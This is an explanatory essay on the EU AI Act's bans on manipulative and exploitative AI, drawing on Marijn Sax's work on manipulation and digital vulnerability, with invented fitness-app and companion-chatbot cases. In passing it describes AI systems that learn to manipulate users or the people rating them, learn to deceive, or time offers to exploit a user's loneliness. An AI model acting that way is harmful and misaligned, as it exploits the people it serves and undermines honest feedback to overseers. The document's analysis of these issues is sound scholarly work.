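# Marijn Sax on the EU AI Act's Bans on Manipulative and Exploitative AI

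## The two bans and Sax's writing on them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose, ranging from systems it leaves unregulated to practices it forbids outright, which are listed in Article 5. The first two prohibitions concern influence over people's behaviour. Article 5(1)(a), the manipulation ban, covers AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating or deceiving people. Article 5(1)(b), the exploitation ban, covers systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation.

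Marijn Sax, an assistant professor at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, studies how apps, websites and platforms steer their users, when such steering becomes manipulation, and what the law can do about it. Sax has written little about the two bans themselves. Most of the ideas in Sax's work that help interpret Article 5 come from texts on manipulation, vulnerability and consumer law, and Sax has mostly not applied them to the AI Act in print.

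### The wording and its conditions

The manipulation ban is a single long sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) split it into four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Any one of the three kinds is enough.
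3. The technique materially distorts how a person or a group behaves, whether as its objective or merely as its effect. It does so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they would otherwise not have decided.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to cause it, to that person, to someone else or to a group.

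All four conditions have to hold at once. The Commission, the EU's executive body, also asks for a plausible causal link from the technique through the distorted behaviour to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series on Article 5 by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts this link as a fifth condition.

A voice-cloning scam shows how the ban's conditions fit together. A fraudster uses a chatbot that imitates the voice of the victim's relative, which is one of the Commission's examples of a deceptive technique. The victim believes the voice and transfers money they would otherwise have kept. The ban applies if the loss is large enough to count as significant, but not if any one of these conditions is missing. Subliminal techniques, such as the Commission's example of text or images that flash by too quickly for conscious notice, also fall under the ban only if the other conditions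 hold.

The exploitation ban has the same structure as the manipulation ban, except for its second condition. It covers AI systems that exploit "any of the vulnerabilities" of a person or specific group "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", as quoted in INNOQ's *Chapter II*, an online edition of the Act. As with the manipulation ban, the system must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and significant harm must have occurred or be reasonably likely. The Future of Privacy Forum repeats two of the Commission's examples: an AI toy that keeps children playing by urging them to complete increasingly risky challenges, and an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products.

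The exploitation ban in Article 5(1)(b) does not require a hidden or deceptive technique. In its online explainer *Prohibited practices*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, mistakenly lists subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques among the ban's conditions, repeating a line from the manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a). Its commentary just below the list correctly says that the manipulation ban is mainly about techniques and the exploitation ban is mainly about protecting particular people. The "informed decision" test is also part of the manipulation ban, and the think tank's list of conditions for the exploitation ban includes no equivalent. As the law is written, an authority using Article 5(1)(b) therefore has to show less about how the system affected its target and more about who the target was.

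Both bans apply to providers, the companies or public bodies that put an AI system on the market or into service, and to deployers, those that use one. Neither ban defines its main terms, but the recitals offer some help. These are numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law and guide their interpretation without being rules themselves. The most important one here is *Recital 29* (in the European Commission's online edition of the Act). Under this recital, significant harm relates to physical health, psychological health and financial interests, and harms may build up over time.

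### From the 2021 proposal to the current text

The Commission's 2021 proposal was much narrower. Its manipulation ban covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort a person's behaviour. The harm had to be physical or psychological. Its exploitation ban protected specific groups whose members were vulnerable because of age or a physical or mental disability, and left out poverty and other social circumstances.

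An intermediate draft still covered only subliminal techniques but replaced "in order to" with a reference to objective or effect, so that a system could fall under the ban because of its effect on people, whatever its maker intended. By April 2023, the draft reproduced in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023) also covered "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", referred to groups as well as individuals, and contained the passage on informed decisions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, European Parliament amendments added the manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, economic harm, and the reference to a person's social or economic situation.

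Most of these changes widened the bans, but some narrowed them. The 2021 text required physical or psychological harm and set no minimum. The final text also covers financial harm, but every kind of harm must now be significant. It is also no longer enough that a technique changed people's behaviour. The technique must have appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision, and they must have decided differently as a result. Between April 2023 and the final version, "likely" harm also became "reasonably likely" harm. The final ban therefore covers many more practices in principle, but sets a demanding test for each of them. The Future of Privacy Forum draws much the same conclusion, calling the threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective.

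The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the two bans have applied since 2 February 2025, well before most of the law. Under *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the chapter on penalties followed six months later, on 2 August 2025. In the summer of 2026, lawmakers amended Article 5 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adding bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both new bans apply from 2 December 2026. Lawmakers left points (a) and (b) unchanged, so what Sax wrote about the manipulation ban in 2025 still concerns the law in force.

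### The status of the Commission's guidelines

Because the Act leaves so much undefined, much of the discussion of Article 5 draws on the Commission's guidelines, which the Act requires it to issue. The Commission consulted companies, civil society organisations, academics and public authorities, and published the guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, they have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July 2025.

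The European Commission states in the opening pages of its guidelines that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. It describes its examples as indicative, since Article 5 requires case-by-case judgement, and promises to review the guidelines regularly. A court is free to interpret "manipulative" more broadly or more narrowly than the Commission does.

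In practice the Commission's guidelines still carry weight. The Commission wrote them for the national authorities that enforce the bans as well as for companies, and the German regulator bases its overview of Article 5 on them. In them, the Commission argues for a narrow reading of all the Article 5 bans because breaches attract the Act's highest fines. A philosopher's account of manipulation competes with the guidelines on fairly open terms, since both interpret undefined words, but an enforcer who needs an answer quickly will probably start from the guidelines.

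### Sax's background

Sax studied political science and philosophy before earning a doctorate in law, according to *Dr. Marijn Sax*, the staff page on the website of the institute, IViR (its Dutch abbreviation). Sax describes the central question of this research as how to understand and judge attempts to influence behaviour in "digital choice environments", meaning apps, sites or services whose operators design, and can keep adjusting, the setting in which users decide. Sax uses ethical theory to inform the interpretation of law.

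Sax's doctoral dissertation, *Between Empowerment and Manipulation* (2021), is the fullest example of that method. It examines for-profit health apps, which promise to help people live more healthily. Sax argues that the continuing commercial relationship between such an app and its users comes with both a promise of empowerment and an almost inevitable risk of manipulation. Sax then proposes new readings of the key concepts in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the EU's main law against unfair treatment of consumers by traders, so that the 2005 directive can deal with the manipulative potential of these apps.

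Sax has published no comparable reading of the AI Act. IViR's publication list, *Sax, M*, has no title on Article 5 among its entries from September 2021 to May 2026, which is nearly the whole period since the Commission proposed the two bans.

### Where Sax writes about the AI Act

Three texts by Sax, alone or with others, bear on the Act. The only sole-authored one that discusses the wording of Article 5(1)(a) is an encyclopedia entry for consumer lawyers, Sax (2025), in *Manipulation*. Sax divides the relevant EU law into two groups. The first consists of laws that mention manipulation by name: the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms; the AI Act; and a regulation on political advertising. Sax regards the DSA as the most relevant of these. The second consists of laws that never use the word but can still apply to manipulative conduct, above all the UCPD.

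Sax devotes one paragraph to the AI Act, first pointing out that most uses of the word "manipulate" in the Act refer to manipulating images, audio or video, not behaviour. Sax then turns to the passages on behaviour, starting with Recital 28's warning about new tools for "manipulative, exploitative and social control practices". Recital 29 adds the requirement of harm, lists technologies such as machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality, and addresses whether a provider's intentions matter. Finally, Sax quotes the words on subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques in Article 5(1) and notes that a harm requirement accompanies them.

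That paragraph is descriptive. Sax does not ask in it whether the harm requirement is too strict or the list of techniques too short, and does not discuss the exploitation ban's list of age, disability and social or economic situation. Sax's criticisms appear elsewhere in the entry and concern the AI Act and the DSA together. Sax observes that these laws use the word "manipulation" without defining it, and warns that this vagueness could make the concept less useful in consumer law. The institute lists the entry under March 2025, the month after the Commission published its guidelines, but Sax does not discuss them there. Sax has therefore yet to comment in print on the Commission's working definition of "purposefully manipulative techniques".

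Sax wrote the second text, *Digital Vulnerability and Manipulation in the Emerging Digital Framework*, with Natali Helberger, a professor of law and digital technology at Amsterdam. It is a fifteen-page chapter in *Digital Fairness for Consumers*, a report that the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) commissioned from independent researchers. BEUC describes the report as a broad analysis of consumer law that covers the AI Act, the DSA and the UCPD. The report appeared on 19 March 2024, almost three months before the date of the final Act and nearly a year before the bans applied, so the chapter predates both the guidelines and any enforcement.

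The third text, *Towards Digital Fairness* (Micklitz, Helberger and colleagues, 2024), is a joint article by eight authors, including Sax and Helberger, that grew out of the same project. They wrote it while Parliament, the Council and the Commission were still negotiating the AI Act, and said they expected the final version to leave the baseline of their arguments unchanged. Their proposals concern the UCPD and the DSA. They use the AI Act as a source of definitions and as a model. For instance, they borrow its notions of developer and deployer, and suggest its rules on technical documentation as a guide to what a company should have to explain in court. They also doubt that the enforcement structure of earlier digital laws, which the AI Act's drafters were copying, is adequate. They do not discuss Article 5 of the AI Act. Whenever they write "Art 5" without naming a law, the context is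 the UCPD, which has its own Article 5.

The article's eight authors divided the underlying research. Monika Namysłowska was responsible for the part on the unfairness test and Peter Rott for the part on the burden of proof. Sax worked on manipulation and vulnerability with Helberger, and on recommender systems (the software that selects what users see) with three colleagues. All eight put their names to the proposals, so these are joint positions rather than Sax's alone.

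Sax's most recent work has moved further towards consumer and platform law. The institute's list for 2025 includes an article on recommender systems under the DSA, another on "gaming" algorithmic systems and a newspaper opinion piece about AI. In May 2026, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) published a policy brief in *Digital Fairness Act* on a planned EU law that would update consumer protection for digital services. The brief is about manipulative and addictive design, which is close to the concern behind the manipulation ban. The ban had by then applied for more than a year, but the authors name only the DSA and the UCPD as the existing instruments that fall short and never mention the AI Act.

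## Manipulation, intent and harm

### Three features of manipulation

Enforcing a ban on manipulation requires telling it apart from ordinary influence, and philosophers disagree about how to do so. Sax does not settle that dispute in the 2025 encyclopedia entry but finds some common ground in recent work. A manipulator uses the target as a pawn to serve the manipulator's own ends, typically by exploiting known or presumed weaknesses or circumstances. The manipulator also tries to keep the practice hidden. Sax writes that these features together explain why people see manipulation as sneaky and insincere.

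Sax offers these as common threads, not as a strict definition, so the account can accommodate a familiar objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) treats manipulation as essentially hidden influence. Other philosophers reply that it can be open, since someone may be obvious about laying on a guilt trip and the victim still gives in. On Sax's looser account, a guilt trip can still count as manipulation, though not as a typical case.

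A gym that wants a member to renew could use persuasion, coercion, deception or manipulation. Staff persuade the member if they explain the benefits or offer a discount, which the member can weigh and decline. They coerce the member if they threaten to publish embarrassing photographs, which leaves no acceptable alternative, although the member knows what is happening. They deceive the member if they falsely claim that the price will double tomorrow. They manipulate the member if they wait until after a disappointing weigh-in to bring up renewal, without saying anything untrue. Rules against false information would not cover the weigh-in tactic. Sax similarly argues that consumer law's rules on misleading information miss the main problem.

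Influence can appeal to emotion without being manipulative. *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2023), a critique of the Commission's 2021 proposal, gives the example of an app that uses peer pressure to help someone stop smoking. Cohen classes this as persuasion because the user wants to quit and knows that the app is meant to influence them.

### The missing definition

Sax objects that EU lawmakers use the word "manipulation" without settling any of these distinctions. Sax's main example is the DSA. Its Recital 67 treats "dark patterns", a name for interface designs that trick or pressure users, as an umbrella term for persuasion, deception, nudging, exploitation, nagging and "roach hotels" (services that are easy to join and hard to leave). The recital defines none of these, and Sax finds no consistent explanation of how they relate. Sax says the AI Act is equally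 unclear about how manipulation differs from persuasion or deception.

In August 2023, while lawmakers could still change the text, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* had called for definitions of subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and of an "informed decision". The final Act doesn't define these four terms, but the Commission's guidelines do.

In its guidelines, the European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those that "are designed or objectively aim to influence, alter, or control" behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy and free choice. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. Sax's three features also appear in the guidelines, each with a qualifier. Manipulative techniques "typically" exploit biases, vulnerabilities or situations, are covert "in most cases", and "often" benefit the manipulator at the target's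 expense. One of the Commission's examples has all three features, a system that secretly reads consumers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy.

These definitions work well for clear cases but less well for hard ones. On the Commission's account, a technique is manipulative if it undermines autonomy, but the guidelines give no independent test for when that happens. They explain the ban's next condition, "material distortion" of behaviour, as involving a degree of "coercion, manipulation, or deception" that goes beyond lawful persuasion, which is circular because it uses the term that needs explaining. They also treat compliance with other laws as a sign that a practice is persuasion, which is useful to a company's lawyers but does not explain what manipulation is. Sax's complaint therefore still holds for the Act itself, and the non-binding guidelines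 answer only part of it.

### The dispute over "subliminal"

The 2021 draft of the manipulation ban covered only subliminal techniques, so early critics concentrated on that word. Cohen argued that the term has no stable boundary, because the point at which people consciously notice a sound or image differs from person to person and shifts with fatigue, hunger and age. What people notice also depends on their attention. Cohen describes a budget airline's website that preselects a paid seat and puts the free option in small print at the bottom of the page, where a careful customer can see it but many will not.

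Cohen's more basic objection was that the draft targeted hidden content, whereas manipulation usually depends on hidden intent. When a tobacco company pays influencers to show its products, teenagers see the cigarettes but don't realize that someone is trying to make them smoke.

Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, tried to solve the problem by interpreting "subliminal" more broadly. Under the narrow definition common in psychology, a technique is subliminal only if people are unaware of the stimulus itself. The authors point out that such stimuli have weak effects, which tend to vanish within about a tenth of a second. A ban limited to them would miss most of the practices that worry critics, such as Uber's messages telling drivers who wanted to stop work how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target. The broader definition covers techniques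 likely to leave people unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. The authors offer it as a guide for designers, not a test of legal compliance. Huawei funded the work.

The European Commission nevertheless adopted something very close to it. Its guidelines define a subliminal technique as one that can influence people while they are unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions or on how they form values and opinions. The Commission's examples include misdirection, which is how Cohen classifies the airline website. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the part about values and opinions highly subjective and expects it to be difficult to apply.

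Read literally, the broad definition covers much ordinary advertising, since few people know why they see a particular advert. Bermúdez and colleagues answer that a technique must predictably leave people unaware, and that the ban also requires distorted behaviour and harm. This is a fair answer, but it means that whether a technique is illegal or tolerated depends mainly on the harm condition.

The word "subliminal" also matters less in the final text, which bans manipulative and deceptive techniques even if they aren't subliminal. Leiser (2024), in *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act*, lists the three kinds of technique correctly but elsewhere treats subliminality as a requirement in every case. Leiser's complaint that "beyond a person's consciousness" is vague applies only to subliminal techniques.

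### Which intention matters

In Sax's summary of Recital 29, the provider's intention does not matter as long as the harm results from manipulative or exploitative practices. The recital itself is slightly narrower: it dispenses only with the intention "to cause significant harm". A provider might also intend to use a manipulative technique, or to distort people's behaviour, and the Act deals with these intentions in different words. The European Commission reads them as follows:

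| Possible intention | Wording | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| To use a manipulative technique | "purposefully" (Article 5(1)(a)) | No human needs to intend it; the system may have learned the technique |
| To distort behaviour | "objective, or the effect" (Article 5(1)(a)) | Enough for this condition, but not necessary |
| To cause significant harm | "not necessary" (Recital 29) | Not required |

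The Commission's reading of "purposefully" is the boldest of the three. The word ordinarily implies intent, but the Commission considers what a technique is designed to do or "objectively" aims to do, and accepts that the aim may be the AI system's alone. A system might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from human feedback if manipulating the people who rate its answers earns it better ratings. The Commission exempts "merely incidental" manipulation, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely.

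A practical argument for this reading is that if the ban required a human purpose, a company could escape it by letting software discover the manipulation. But a court could object that the reading makes "purposefully" nearly redundant. It is also unclear whether "purposefully" applies to deception in the phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The Commission assumes that it does not, and includes systems that learn to deceive without anyone intending it.

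Recital 29 also says that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider could not control or reasonably foresee. This looks out of place in a law that does not require such an intention. The European Commission treats it as a point about causation, so a provider is not responsible when a user becomes depressed because of unknown events in their own life. The Commission also asks whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took measures to prevent it, which resembles a test of negligence more than one of motive.

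### Proving manipulation

Philosophers usually treat manipulation as intentional. They also treat it as what Sax, following Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, calls a success concept, meaning that someone has been manipulated only if the attempt worked. Both ideas suit everyday moral judgement, but Sax argues that they would be difficult to prove if the law required them. An authority would have to show, for each person, that the company meant to manipulate them and succeeded. Such evidence would be hard to obtain because online manipulation can affect very many people at once and is partly hidden.

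Sax takes a possible solution from the same authors. Authorities would examine the deliberate choices behind the design and operation of a digital choice environment, and ask whether one could reasonably expect those choices to manipulate at least some users. Intention would still matter, but it would be the intention to build and run the service in a certain way. Design documents and test results can show this intention much more easily than what someone meant to do to a particular user.

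Sax does not say whether Article 5 already works like this. Compared with the proposal, the ban is easier to enforce in some ways and harder in others. Its reference to "effect" removes the need to prove a motive. It is less clear whether the technique must succeed, because the ban refers to a technique "causing" people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission, borrowing from consumer law, considers it enough that the technique is capable of having this effect, judged objectively and in the light of scientific knowledge and real-world information about the system. On that reading, the ban comes close to what Sax recommends.

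Proof is again a problem with harm, because an authority must also trace the harm back to the technique. Cohen expected this to be a major hurdle because it is hard to explain or predict what deep-learning systems do. Leiser reached much the same view of the Act's final text. The guidelines soften the requirement to a plausible link. Sax's remedy does not help here, because one can expect a design to manipulate people without expecting it to harm them.

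### How much harm is significant

Although Sax does not assess the harm requirement, the philosophical work Sax draws on suggests why it matters. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, accept that online manipulation can cost people money but argue that its deeper harm is the challenge to their autonomy. Under the manipulation ban, damage to autonomy helps to establish that behaviour was distorted, but the authority must also show significant harm. Cohen holds that manipulation is objectionable even for a good cause, because it takes away the target's chance to reflect. The Commission, by contrast, says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, since any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

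The Act does not say how large a harm must be to count. The European Commission lists several considerations:

- how severe the harm is
- its context and cumulative effects
- its scale and intensity
- how vulnerable the affected people are
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible

The Commission derives its criteria for significant harm partly by analogy with other EU law, citing two Court of Justice judgments on protected nature sites. Death, serious injury and incitement to self-harm count as significant, while bruises and passing discomfort generally do not. The Commission gives no monetary threshold for financial harm.

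Small harms to one person can add up to a significant one. Recital 29 refers to harms that accumulate over time, and under the guidelines even brief, reversible effects may matter if they occur often. It is less clear whether small harms spread over many people count as significant. The Commission says that the number of people affected is relevant to significance, but also that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". This most naturally means that many trivial losses do not add up to a significant harm, though scale can make a serious harm worse.

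The ban covers significant harm to a "group of persons", and a group can lose a great deal even when each member loses little. The Commission also wants authorities to consider indirect and systemic effects. A court could use this to count the total loss, though it would have to depart from the Commission's sentence about individual effects. Cohen criticised the 2021 draft for overlooking cumulative and collective harms, such as voter manipulation. The final text answers part of that criticism by adding groups and harm that accumulates over time, but whether it covers small losses spread across many people remains uncertain.

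### A fitness app under the ban

An invented case shows how these questions fit together. Its background comes from Sax's article *Optimization of what?* (2021), which argues that for-profit health apps optimise for engagement, as a way of turning users into paying customers, rather than for health.

A hypothetical free fitness app offers an optional subscription at €90 a year. A machine-learning system writes thousands of prompts, tries them on random groups of users and keeps those that sell the most subscriptions. The most successful is a late-evening message to people who have just missed three workouts: "People who stop now rarely start again." Nobody at the company wrote the message or chose its timing. In the tests, 2% of such users subscribe after a neutral reminder and 5% after the late-night message. The company sends the late-night message to 200,000 people and gains about 6,000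 extra subscriptions, worth €540,000.

The message has all three of Sax's features: it serves the company's ends, it works through users' discouragement, and users do not know why it reached them at that moment. Whether the company has broken the law depends on the four conditions of the manipulation ban.

The requirement that an AI system be in use is easily met. The software infers from data which messages to produce and send, so it fits the Act's definition of an AI system, and the company has put it into service.

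The company's message may be a prohibited technique. Users can read it, so it is not subliminal in the narrow sense. It may be in the broad sense, and Bermúdez and colleagues specifically mention messages refined through repeated testing and personalisation. The stronger argument is that the technique is purposefully manipulative. The company did not choose the message, but it did choose to select for sales alone, so the result is hardly incidental. Sax's design-based approach supports this argument. If the claim about people who stop is false, the technique may also be deceptive. The company would reply that Recital 29 protects common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising. But the recital protects them only if they comply with other applicable law, so the company would first have to show that its prompts are lawful under consumer law.

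**Distorted behaviour.** The company's own tests are good evidence that about three in every hundred recipients subscribed because of the late-night message, though nobody can tell which three. Since a discount would also raise sales without distorting behaviour, the authority must show that the message appreciably impaired users' ability to make an informed decision. It could point to the message's timing and to how few subscriptions it sells at other times of day. The European Commission would have the authority consider the average member of the targeted group, or particular individuals if the prompts are highly personalised.

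The case probably fails on **significant harm**. For most people, an unwanted €90 subscription is an annoyance, and the €540,000 total does not change the effect on each of them. An authority might still succeed in cases involving users in serious financial difficulty, or if similar prompts led the same people to buy one extra after another.

The outcome changes if the system detects that people who train every day are more likely to subscribe, and starts urging exhausted users to skip their rest days. The Commission discusses a similar case, a well-being chatbot that encourages excessive exercise without rest or water. It considers the ban applicable if some users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious health problems, even if the provider did not intend this. The fitness company's best defence would then be to show that it had tested for this danger and restricted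 the prompts to prevent it.

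## Whose vulnerability the law protects

The exploitation ban covers only people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. The users in the fitness app example have only three missed workouts in common, so an authority would have to rely on the manipulation ban. Sax and several co-authors reject the thinking behind such lists. They argue that every consumer is vulnerable in digital markets, and that the law should address what companies do with that vulnerability.

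### The three listed grounds

Galli and Novelli (2024) conclude in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act* that the list of grounds seems exhaustive. Any kind of weakness can count, but only if it results from one of the listed grounds. For example, a child's trust in a talking toy counts because it results from the child's age.

The Commission's guidelines apply the age ground to children and older people. For disability, Recital 29 uses the definition in the EU's accessibility directive. It covers physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments that, together with barriers in society, may hinder a person's full participation. The impairment must be long-term, so a broken arm or a brief period of distress would not count.

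The ground "a specific social or economic situation" causes the most difficulty. Recital 29 gives only two examples: people living in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. Before the Commission published its guidelines, Galli and Novelli found it unclear whether the phrase also covered passing states such as temporary unemployment, recent migration or a short financial crisis. The Commission has since accepted that such states may count. But it reads "specific" as referring to a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, which excludes conditions that anyone can experience. It gives loneliness as an example of an excluded condition, but adds that the manipulation ban may apply instead.

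Galli and Novelli also point out that Article 5 does not address how vulnerabilities combine. Bello y Villarino (2025), in *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement*, gives the example of a system that targets an elderly consumer through their age, cognitive impairment and little digital experience all at once. The usual test in consumer law is how the average member of the targeted group would react. Bello y Villarino doubts that this test works when an algorithm tailors its approach to one person.

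According to the Future of Privacy Forum, both bans are meant, under the guidelines, to protect people from becoming "mere tools for achieving certain ends". Anyone can be used this way, which raises the question of why the exploitation ban needs a list of vulnerabilities.

### Vulnerability as everyone's condition

Helberger, Sax, the communication researcher Joanna Strycharz and the legal scholar Hans-W. Micklitz make the fullest case against such lists in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022). They start from the philosopher Joel Anderson's minimal definition, that people are vulnerable to the extent that they cannot prevent events that would undermine what matters to them. On this definition, vulnerability depends both on a person's own traits and on who or what has power over them.

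They then distinguish "dispositional" vulnerabilities, which are potential, from "occurrent" ones, which have materialised. Suppose a shop's software records which sales tactics work on a customer. The customer is dispositionally vulnerable from that moment, even if the shop never uses the record. The vulnerability becomes occurrent when the shop uses the record to steer them.

Operators of digital choice environments collect data continuously, test different versions on different users and keep what sells. The authors describe this as an automated search for exploitable weaknesses. Because everybody has biases and weak moments, such a search could find something to use against anyone. The authors conclude that vulnerability is the norm among consumers, and that "vulnerabilities are the product of digital consumer markets". Their evidence shows that companies have the tools and the incentive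 to run this search, but not how many people the companies sway.

The authors call the resulting condition digital vulnerability and describe it as architectural, relational and data-driven. It is architectural because it comes from the design of the service. A social media platform controls the screen on which users choose their privacy settings, so it can test which layout leads people to share the most data, then use that data to improve the layout. Facebook has also built messaging, shopping and news into one service, so users can still go elsewhere but have fewer occasions to notice the alternatives.

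Digital vulnerability is relational because it grows with the relationship between company and user. The provider of a health app asks users for trust and personal data, and promises better support in return. The longer people use the app, the more the provider learns about them and the harder they may find it to leave. The provider can use that knowledge to support a user's exercise plan or to work out when they are likely to pay.

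Pokémon Go illustrates the data-driven part. Players hatch virtual eggs by walking around the real world, and can pay small sums for the incubators the eggs need. The game's developer, Niantic, tracks where players go and how they play. It can change which creatures hatch, see how this affects incubator sales, and then announce a limited-time event with popular creatures and a bulk discount on incubators.

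Helberger and colleagues consider a practice unfair when a seller targets a vulnerability to influence behaviour. Merely reaching vulnerable people is not enough, because on their account that would make all online selling unfair. They also advise against using the word "manipulation" in a revised UCPD, because they think it implies intent, and they want the law to examine the design of a service instead. Sax is less strict on this point in a 2025 encyclopedia entry, which locates the relevant intention in the design choices themselves.

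### How the AI Act's approach compares

The 2022 article discusses the narrower exploitation ban in the Commission's 2021 draft. It calls the draft's concept of vulnerability "equally limited" to that of the UCPD, which refers to infirmity, age and credulity, but also describes progress. Under the UCPD, a consumer's vulnerability mainly affects the viewpoint from which a court judges a practice, whereas the draft AI Act made exploiting a vulnerability part of the wrong.

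The final Act answers some of their criticism. By adding social and economic situations to the list of vulnerabilities, lawmakers recognised that vulnerability can have external causes, such as poverty. But they kept the list, which still separates vulnerable people from everyone else.

Helberger and Sax returned to the subject in their 2024 chapter, *Digital Vulnerability and Manipulation in the Emerging Digital Framework*. Galli and Novelli recommend it as a comparative review of references to vulnerability in recent EU digital laws, including the DSA, the Data Act and the regulation on political advertising.

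Two of the 2022 authors have since taken a more favourable view of the AI Act in *Escher's Relativity*, an editorial written without Sax. Helberger, Micklitz and Twigg-Flesner (2025) write that laws such as the DSA and the AI Act now reflect the idea that vulnerability is the norm. They credit the AI Act with extending the concept to migrants, people in poverty, minorities and people who receive public benefits. This description fits the Act as a whole better than the exploitation ban. According to a blog post from Oxford University Press (2024), the Act's references to benefits and migration are in Recitals 58 and 60, which concern high-risk systems that the Act regulates but does not forbid.

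The part of the Act closest to the 2022 article is also about high-risk systems. When the Commission considers adding to the list of such systems, Article 7(2)(h) requires it to consider power imbalances and people who are "in a vulnerable position in relation to the deployer", for instance because the deployer knows more. Bello y Villarino thinks this provision is of little help in interpreting the exploitation ban because it serves a different purpose. A company could go further and argue that lawmakers knew how to describe vulnerability as a relationship and chose not to in Article 5.

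### A lonely user at night

An invented case, which applies the 2022 article's concepts but does not come from Sax, shows why the choice between these two ideas matters. A 41-year-old with a steady job, no disability and no money problems talks to a companion chatbot most evenings. The system infers from the length and timing of the messages that this user is lonely after 11 p.m., and it learns to offer a €20 voice session at that hour. The user accepts one offer in 50 during the day but one in five at night. With one offer every night, the user buys 73 sessions a year for €1,460.

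The case fits the wider concept closely. Anyone can be lonely. The company learned about this user's loneliness through months of conversation, and it controls when the offers appear. The user's dispositional vulnerability becomes occurrent once the system starts timing its offers to the hours when the user feels lonely.

The exploitation ban probably does not apply. Forty-one is not a vulnerable age, and loneliness is not a long-term impairment, although chronic depression might be. The Commission also excludes loneliness from the social situations the ban covers.

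Galli and Novelli propose reading "specific social situation" to include interaction with an AI system, because they regard vulnerability as a feature of every such interaction, stronger or weaker depending on the design. That would cover the lonely user. Recital 29 gives the proposal some support, since it refers to situations likely to make people "more vulnerable to exploitation". But if every conversation with a chatbot is a specific social situation, the word "specific" excludes almost nobody, and the grounds of age and disability become largely redundant. A court might more easily accept a narrower reading that covers only long relationships with companion chatbots.

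The manipulation ban protects everyone, so it can apply whatever the user's age or circumstances. The technique resembles the Commission's example of a system that secretly reads emotions to time its offers. It is harder to show that the timing appreciably impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision. The user knows the price and what a session involves, and the company would compare itself to a pizzeria that advertises at dinner time. An authority could reply that people know why they see a pizza advert at that hour, but this user does not know that the system times its offer for a lonely moment.

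It is also uncertain whether the harm is significant, since even a total cost of €1,460 over a year may not be enough for someone with a steady income. The authority would have a stronger case if the user had stopped sleeping properly or seeing friends.

The manipulation ban can therefore cover some cases that the exploitation ban does not, but it requires the authority to prove more. If the user were 78 and isolated because of old age, the authority could rely on the exploitation ban and its lighter burden of proof, but would still have to show significant harm. If the lonely user had bought only three sessions, neither ban would be likely to apply, even with a wider definition of vulnerability.

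### The proposed Article 5a of the UCPD

In their joint proposals, Micklitz and colleagues would write the wider idea into consumer law and also lower the harm threshold. Under their draft Article 5a of the UCPD, a digital commercial practice is unfair if it meets two conditions:

1. It breaches "digital professional diligence", another law, or both.
2. It materially distorts a consumer's autonomous decision-making, or is likely to, in a way that causes or is likely to cause harm.

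Digital professional diligence means that a trader does not exploit digital asymmetry or digital vulnerability. Digital asymmetry is the trader's advantage over the consumer, and it has three parts. The trader knows more about how a practice works (informational asymmetry), benefits from an unequal commercial relationship (relational asymmetry), and controls the data or the design of the digital choice environment (structural asymmetry). Digital vulnerability is everyone's susceptibility to having such power differences exploited. It has external causes, such as default settings, and internal ones, such as personal biases or a lack of digital skills.

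| | Exploitation ban | Manipulation ban | Proposed Article 5a UCPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | People vulnerable on a listed ground | Anyone | Any consumer |
| Conduct | Exploiting that vulnerability through AI | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in an AI system | Exploiting digital asymmetry or vulnerability, or breaking another law, with or without AI |
| Harm | Significant, actual or reasonably likely | Significant, actual or reasonably likely | Any harm, actual or likely |
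| The lonely user | Probably not covered | Possibly covered | Probably covered |

The harm test in Article 5a is much easier to meet than the AI Act's. The harm need not be significant, and "likely" replaces "reasonably likely". The authors also want to cover more than economic harm, so lost sleep might count as well as lost money. A recital in their proposal says the impact on consumers may sometimes be negligible, which suggests courts could ignore trivial cases. Three unwanted sessions, costing €60, might still meet the test.

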